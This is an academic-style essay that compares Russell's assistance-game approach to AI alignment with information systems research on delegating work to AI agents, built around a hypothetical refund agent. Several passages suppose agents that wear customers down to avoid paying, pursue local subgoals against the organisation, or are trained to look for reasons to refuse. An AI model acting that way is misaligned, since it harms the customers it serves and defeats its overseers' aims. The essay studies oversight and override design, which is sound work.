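Two designers may also feel differently about whether dignity outranks safety, and so disagree about whether to take the camera out of the bathroom. Phenomenologists can say that people are sometimes blind to a value, as some people are blind to certain colours. But a physicist can settle an argument about colour by measuring the light, while the designers have no instrument to show which of them is blind to a value. Sutrop (2020), in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, warns that AI developers underestimate how hard it is to decide which values, or whose, a machine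 should serve when there are many values and moral principles. Her warning also applies to Russell, who still needs a rule for conflicts between people, but it is more damaging to a theory that promises one correct ranking of values.

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a public statement of principles, asks people to shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell replies that we cannot necessarily put those values and needs into words, so we must build machines that respond to them "whatever they are". Scheler might partly agree, since he thought people feel values before they can describe them. But a machine that does not share those feelings has to learn about values in another way, and the obvious sources are a designer's description and the behaviour of the people it serves.

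The two halves of the phenomenological proposal are also in tension. If tools change how people understand what matters, a finite set of values may not stay adequate for long. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, Van de Poel (2022) summarises his work with Olya Kudina, which holds that new technologies sometimes change values themselves. Their example is explainability, which people began to treat as a value because machine learning is opaque. Kudina's later book, *Moral hermeneutics and technology* (2024), describes morality as dynamic and examines how technology affects the meaning of values.

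A follower of Scheler can answer that the values stay the same while our awareness of them changes. On this view, explainability is a new demand that expresses an old value, being treated as someone who deserves a reason. The answer is coherent, but it does not help the designer much, because she has to revise her list either way. Klenk (2020) offers a more practical approach in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*. He criticises the idea that a technology gets its values from its functions and its designers' intentions, because this makes the values hard to know and unable to change. He asks instead which actions an artefact makes more likely in its circumstances. For the care system, that means counting the daughter's phone calls before and after the morning messages begin.

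A designer could also combine the two approaches by using the study of values to set the machine's initial beliefs. If reflection on care suggests that most people in the woman's position want company, the designer might set the initial probability that she wants it at 90% instead of 50%. Two cancellations would then reduce it to 36%, so the system would still have good reason to ask before changing anything. Russell could readily accept this, since his approach has always needed a sensible prior. A phenomenologist could also accept it as a way of deciding how often the carer should come, while denying that any number of cancelled visits could show that companionship was not worth having.

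## Why did the two discussions develop apart, and do they meet now?

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that her £60 coat never arrived, but the courier recorded leaving it on her doorstep. The agent can refund her, refuse, or pass the claim to an employee. A researcher who studies assistance games and one who studies information systems could each write a good paper about this agent without reading the other's.

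### Two ways to study a refund

The first researcher would reduce the shop to one manager and one machine. The manager knows how much she values a customer's goodwill compared with the money she loses on false claims, and the machine has to infer this from what she does. The researcher would then prove when the machine should pay and when it should ask, or train it in a simulated shop and count its mistakes. Experiments with real people are rarer and usually small, like the one in which 16 people built houses with AssistanceZero.

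The IS researcher would begin with the shop as it is. Someone authorised the agent to pay out £60, and someone has to answer to a customer it wrongly refuses. The employees who used to decide now do other work or have left. All of this falls within the field, because the stated aims of MIS Quarterly (2026) cover how organisations build and manage computing services, how people use them, and what they cost and change.

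| | Research on assistance games | IS research |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | An idealised person and machine | A system at work in an organisation |
| Usual methods | Proofs, simulations, some user studies | Interviews, surveys, experiments, case studies, some formal models |
| What counts as evidence | A theorem, or a better score than rival methods | A pattern in what people do or report, with a theory to explain it |
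| Main outlets | Computer science conferences | The field's own journals |
| Meaning of "alignment" | The machine serves what people want | Traditionally, technology fits the business strategy |
| Question about the refund agent | When should it pay without asking? | Who may let it pay, and who answers for its mistakes? |

The older IS meaning of "alignment" survives in the aims of *The Journal of Strategic Information Systems*, which include "strategy alignment", according to the journal's page on MyHuiban. In this sense, an agent that pays refunds quickly is aligned with a shop that competes by making returns easy. An agent that wears customers down until they give up could be equally well aligned with a shop that wants to hold on to its money. A machine that followed Russell's first principle would have to count the customers' preferences too.

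### When software stops being a tool

For a long time, IS researchers pictured a person using a program to get something done. In 2021 Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping proposed studying delegation instead, because newer software can take over a task and act on its own. As Svensson and Keller describe the framework in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, the person and the software each have endowments (what they know and can do), preferences and a role. The person appraises the software, transfers some rights and responsibilities to it, and then coordinates with it by checking progress or changing the rules. How well the task goes affects what the person delegates next.

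The shop's manager might try the agent on 200 old claims, let it pay up to £100 on its own, read a sample of its decisions every Friday, and lower the limit after a bad week. She has granted the agent the right to pay up to that limit, and the agent's confidence does not change the limit. In an assistance game, the machine has no such rights, and whether it acts alone depends on its estimates of her preferences and reliability.

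Baird and Maruping also give the software preferences of its own, which Russell's first principle rules out. Svensson and Keller trace a chatbot's preferences to RLHF. That is a fair description of current products, but Russell objects to giving software such preferences, since the manager did not choose them and may not know what they are.

Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students on an information systems degree in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. They found five recurring patterns in how the students worked with the chatbots, which affected how well student and chatbot understood each other, how willing the students were to delegate, their mental effort, their confidence, and their ability to get the chatbot out of a "thought loop". The students did most of the coordinating. The chatbots asked for clarification in only a few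 instances, which agrees with the computer scientists' finding that they rarely ask. But the students had volunteered, their assignments had low stakes, and the interviewer had taught part of the course. The researchers also coded only what fitted Baird and Maruping's categories, so the interviews could illustrate the framework but were unlikely to contradict it.

The interest in delegation is older than the framework. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, trace it to IS papers from 1986 and 1991 on dividing decisions between managers and software. They warn that organisations should settle who decides what before AI systems make decisions "beyond our understanding or control". They also worry that people will hold on to decisions that a machine would make better. The warning is close to Russell's own, but he does not appear among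 their 25 references.

In an appendix to *Agentic AI* that compares several literatures on software agents, Li, Reinhard and Leimeister (2026) list "Russell 2019", presumably *Human Compatible*, beside Baird and Maruping as a core source for IS research on such systems. In their summary of that research, people often set goals as open-ended, ambiguous tasks that the system has to interpret, which is close to the starting point of an assistance game. Li and colleagues describe what such a system must be able to do, but not the mathematics of how it should interpret an ambiguous goal.

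### Whose agent is it?

Maruping later co-wrote one of the first studies in a leading IS journal to use "AI alignment" in the computer scientists' sense. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) asked whether people who trust a company also trust the AI system it makes. Across four randomised experiments, they found that trust in the creator carried over more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or when the system was autonomous.

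This makes sense for the refund agent, because if the company that made it can change its goals at any time, a customer can infer a good deal about the agent from her opinion of the company. If she can change the goals herself, or if nobody can, her opinion of the company matters less. She might still trust an agent she can steer for reasons unrelated to its maker, so the finding does not mean that people distrust such systems.

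Saffarizadeh and colleagues conclude that developers should decide whose goals an AI system is to serve, and should stop using one form of alignment for everybody. Russell also wants a separate model of each person's preferences. Saffarizadeh and colleagues recommend that researchers study the user, the system and its creator together, which adds a party missing from the basic assistance game. A study of the refund agent would have to include at least one more party, the customer who wants her £60, because the agent's creator is a software company and its user is the shop.

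The experiments measured people's trust in a system, which is only loosely connected to whether the system deserves it. For example, a customer may trust an agent whose makers trained it to look for reasons to refuse her. IS researchers can find out when people rely on a system, but they need something like the computer scientists' tests to find out whether that reliance is justified.

Vladimir Zwass, editor of the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, looked beyond trust when he introduced the issue that contains these experiments. In *Editorial Introduction*, Zwass (2024) wrote that autonomous AI systems could come to pose existential threats, and that the IS community should work out where it can help to contain them. He referred readers to a new statement on extreme risks by 25 leading figures in AI, apparently *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Russell co-wrote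 and *Science* published that year. The editorial shows that the long-term concern had reached the head of a major IS journal, although it does not commit anyone to research.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

A workplace's rules never cover everything, and people and AI agents that work together will develop habits to fill the gaps. *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies* (Grisold, Berente and Seidel, 2025, *MIS Quarterly*) offers a theory of how this happens and what managers should do about it. It combines research on social norms with predictive processing, a theory that minds constantly predict what will happen next and revise their model when they are wrong. A norm holds while everyone's predictions come true. When a situation surprises people or machines, they revise their predictions, and a new norm can emerge.

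Suppose the refund agent begins to accept a photograph of an empty doorstep as proof that a parcel never came. Employees notice and do the same. Customers learn to send photographs, and some soon send pictures generated by another AI system. Nobody chose this norm, and it now helps thieves. Grisold and colleagues advise managers to give agents norms that can evolve, monitor the results, and intervene when necessary, so that new norms stay within guardrails set with people's values in mind.

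The agents that Grisold and colleagues describe learn what others will do by being surprised. The robot in an assistance game also revises its belief when the human does something unexpected, but its belief is about what the human wants. If a shop ignores every complaint sent at a weekend, employees and regular customers will come to expect this, and the norm will be stable even though the customers dislike it. Someone has to notice the difference between what people expect and what they want, and Grisold and colleagues assign that job to managers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also favour norms over preferences, would give the people affected a say in setting those norms.

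Grisold and colleagues present a design theory. Information systems researchers judge such theories partly by whether their principles work when somebody builds on them, and this one has not yet been tested that way.

### Contracts for software

In 2026 the editors of several IS journals invited papers on AI agents. The most detailed invitation is the Journal of Management Information Systems' *Agentic Organizations* (2026). Its editors ask how organisations should write "delegation contracts", which would specify what an agent may do, what it must never do, who monitors it, who can override it, what records it keeps, and how the organisation corrects mistakes. They also ask how to stop agents from pursuing local subgoals at the expense of the organisation's objectives. A refund agent that keeps payouts low by driving customers away would be an example, and an ordinary case of Russell's standard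 model going wrong.

MIS Quarterly Executive, a journal that managers read, has issued a similar invitation, *Designing, Managing, and Scaling the Delegation of Work to AI Agents*. Its editors have planned a workshop in Lisbon for 12 December 2026 and particularly want evidence from real organisations, including failures. *Shaping the Future of Agentic Systems*, in the Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems, lists human values and value alignment among its topics. Its guest editors also ask how people negotiate goals with a system that an organisation introduced for one purpose but that embodies goals of its own.

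The Scandinavian editors and those of the *Journal of Management Information Systems* both cite Baird and Maruping, but neither group cites Russell or any paper on assistance games. Their questions about override and escalation are still close to those in the off-switch game, and also raise a difficulty that the game's mathematics leaves out.

Suppose 90 of every 100 refund claims are honest and 10 are false. Paying an honest claim is worth 20 points to the shop and its customer together, paying a false one loses 60, and refusing a claim counts as 0. Having an employee review a claim uses 2 points of her time. When she is attentive, she catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. When the agent sends her every claim, she starts clicking "approve" without reading, catches only 20% of the false claims, and wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones.

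| What the agent does | Points per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| Pays every claim without asking | 1,200 |
| Sends every claim to her, and she stays attentive | 1,390 |
| Sends every claim to her, and she stops reading | 1,102 |
| Sends her only the most suspicious 20, of which 8 are false, and she stays attentive | 1,532 |

The off-switch game treats a person's reliability as fixed, but in a workplace it depends on how often the machine asks her. An agent that measured her reliability on a quiet day would send her everything, and would do worse than if it had never asked. If it then measured her again, it would find her not worth consulting and stop. A good agent therefore has to ration its questions. The editors of the Journal of Management Information Systems include this problem, under the names "escalation fatigue" and "rubber-stamping", among the concepts they want researchers to use.

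### What a review of 172 papers covers

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the computer science literature on value alignment. The researchers searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for English-language papers up to November 2023 tagged there as computer science, and found 734. After screening these and adding 44 papers from their bibliographies, they had 172. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and the full text of 85.

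A single researcher labelled passages by topic, without a preset list of labels, and then grouped the labels into themes. This produced six themes: why and how people study alignment; what makes it difficult; values themselves, including how they change; how people and machines reason about values; how people and machines work together in teams; and how developers design and test aligned systems. Another researcher might have grouped the passages differently.

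McKinlay and colleagues found that many papers define value alignment poorly or not at all, and use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They define alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process involves expressing abstract values and putting them into practice in different settings, while allowing for the limits of human and machine thinking and for conflicts between groups. On this definition, the shop could not finish aligning its refund agent before launch and would have to keep adjusting it as customers, staff and the agent itself changed. Russell likewise insisted in 2026 that developers cannot align a system once and leave it alone, and the IS researchers' interest in monitoring and renegotiation is consistent with this view.

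The definition is broad enough for both fields, but the sample is narrower. Scopus can give a paper several tags, so the filter did not exclude every paper from outside computer science. The phenomenological proposal by Han and colleagues, which came partly from IS researchers, supplied the most passages on the first theme and the second most on values. But when McKinlay and colleagues chose the 85 papers to read in full, they preferred work on building systems to work on governance, and left out papers about a single value. Much IS research on AI concerns governance or a single value such as fairness. The 2021 review of IS journals also left out papers that were mainly about ethics. Each review therefore excluded some of the work in which the two fields were most likely to overlap.

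In the sample, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper on assistance games was prominent, and there was more research on learning rewards than on which values to choose. McKinlay and colleagues also quote a list of disciplines that alignment needs, including psychology, law, history, anthropology and economics. Information systems is not on that list or on Russell's lists.

### What kept them apart?

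Nobody has established why the two discussions developed separately, but some explanations have more support than others.

The best-documented explanation is that the fields ask different questions. The Journal of Management Information Systems calls for papers that identify such things as the goal an organisation has delegated, the tools the agent can use and the arrangements for holding someone accountable. A theorem about one manager and one machine does not identify any of these. Computer scientists have concentrated on how a machine can learn a reward. This evidence does not show that the difference kept the two discussions apart, since people who ask different questions about the same subject often read each other's work.

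Different methods explain less of the separation than one might expect, because IS researchers use formal models too. The issue that Zwass introduced in 2024 also contains a formal model of when companies should update their products and a game-theoretic model of customised online shopping. Many IS researchers could follow the proof in *The Off-Switch Game*.

The two discussions use different vocabulary. The *Keyword Index* of the Journal of Management Information Systems lists only one article under "AI alignment", by Saffarizadeh and colleagues. In 2026 the journal published Maryam Ghasemaghaei's study of "organizational-AI misalignment", which the index places under "AI trust". The study's title, *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, suggests another meaning of alignment, concerning the gap between what an organisation says and what it does with AI. A computer scientist who searched for "alignment"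 in IS journals would have found mostly articles on business strategy and missed the work on delegation. A common vocabulary might have brought the fields together sooner, but this is conjecture.

Different time horizons probably also kept the two discussions apart. About a quarter of the papers in the first stage of McKinlay and colleagues' analysis cited Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. IS researchers usually need an organisation that already uses the system they want to study, and until recently few shops had software that could assess a customer's story and pay her. If this explanation is right, IS researchers should have turned to the subject once such software arrived, and the 2026 special issues fit that prediction. But an academic fashion would produce much the same pattern, and Baird and Maruping published their framework before ChatGPT existed.

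Slow journals may have delayed any reply. Papers that reach the *Journal of Management Information Systems* by February 2027 will appear in the summer of 2028, when the agents they describe will be several generations old. Computer scientists usually post their papers online before a conference accepts them. But slow publication can explain a gap of only two or three years, and hardly anybody cited the other side for ten. Universities may also have rewarded IS researchers for writing only for their own field's journals, which is plausible but also conjecture.

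Another obstacle, which McKinlay and colleagues report from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, is that people trained in the humanities are good at spotting moral hazards but often cannot describe them in a form engineers can use. Engineers have the same trouble in reverse. This may well explain the distance between engineers and philosophers, but it is a weaker explanation for IS researchers, whose field exists largely to connect engineers with the people who use what they build.

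### The same subject under other names?

IS researchers could answer that they have studied value alignment for decades under another name. The best example is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s. A designer who uses it moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. She asks which values a technology affects and for whom, finds out how those people understand and weigh the values, and examines how particular technical features support or obstruct those values. Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning explained the method in a 2006 chapter called *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*.

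One of their examples is a large screen that gives people in a windowless office a live view of a public plaza. The researchers studied how the view affected the office workers and asked people in the plaza how they felt about being on camera. They use the term indirect stakeholders for people who are affected by a system but do not use it. If the refund agent worked for an online marketplace, a small trader who bears the loss whenever it accepts a false claim would be an indirect stakeholder. A machine that learned preferences only from the marketplace's managers might never learn the trader's.

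Research on "responsible AI", which deals with principles such as fairness and accountability, also covers some of these issues. The September 2026 issue of MIS Quarterly includes a design theory for AI fairness by Arun Rai, Jing Tian and Ling Xue. A 2025 article in MIS Quarterly Executive describes how the Danish Business Authority keeps evaluating its AI systems after putting them into use. Whether or not its staff use that term, this practice would count as alignment under McKinlay and colleagues' definition.

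The counter-view is right that design and IS researchers were asking whose values a system serves, and who may overrule it, long before Russell's 2014 essay. They had also worked on improving how people express their values, goals and preferences, and value sensitive design is largely a method for doing that. McKinlay and colleagues list this task as an opportunity for future research because no paper in their sample explicitly attempted it.

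These researchers did not have Russell's mechanism. In value sensitive design, people discover the values and then change the technology. If the shop's customers hate photographing their doorsteps, a designer has to find this out and rewrite the rule, so the method depends on how often somebody checks. Russell would have the agent itself detect their irritation and ask them about it, which depends on how good its model of people is.

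Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, comes close to combining the two. Ferreira, who works for a company called Wyrde AI, describes a personal assistant that is always present and must decide when to act, ask, wait or stay silent. The assistant estimates its user's situation with calibrated uncertainty, roughly as Russell would want, but it acts only within a standing mandate that the user can revoke. Ferreira separates the power to revoke this mandate from the power to switch the machine off, because different people may hold them. For example, the shop could withdraw the refund agent's authority to pay while the software company kept the agent running. The off-switch game gives both powers to one person. The paper is purely theoretical.

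### What each side could test

Theorems about deference depend on how people make mistakes, and IS researchers are well placed to measure that. They could mix invented claims with known right answers into a real employee's queue, varying the sums from £10 to £500 and the workload from 20 claims a day to 200. If people are noisily rational, they should make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. If their mistakes depend mainly on how tired they are, a designer who relied on the usual formula would build an agent that asks too often and trusts the answers too much.

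Computer scientists could do something similar for IS theories. They could simulate a shop with hundreds of customers and several agents, let norms develop, and see how often a manager has to check to catch a harmful norm before it takes hold. Grisold and colleagues advise monitoring and intervening, and the simulation would give an estimate of how much monitoring is enough.

The two fields would need each other to compare delegation contracts with an agent's uncertainty about what people want. A large retailer could randomly assign customers' claims to an agent with fixed limits, an agent that learns from employees' corrections what the company wants, or an agent that does both. The comparison would be most informative during an event that nobody had planned for, such as a courier strike that makes most claims of missing parcels true. The agent with fixed limits would probably keep refusing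 honest customers until somebody rewrote its contract. The learning agent would probably adapt after a few corrections, but a careless employee could also teach it to pay fraudulent claims. The third agent could adapt too, and its spending limit would cap the losses from mistaken corrections.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues' method would fit the same trial. Researchers could tell some customers, but not others, that the agent consults an employee when it is unsure, and compare how much each group trusts the agent with how often it is right.
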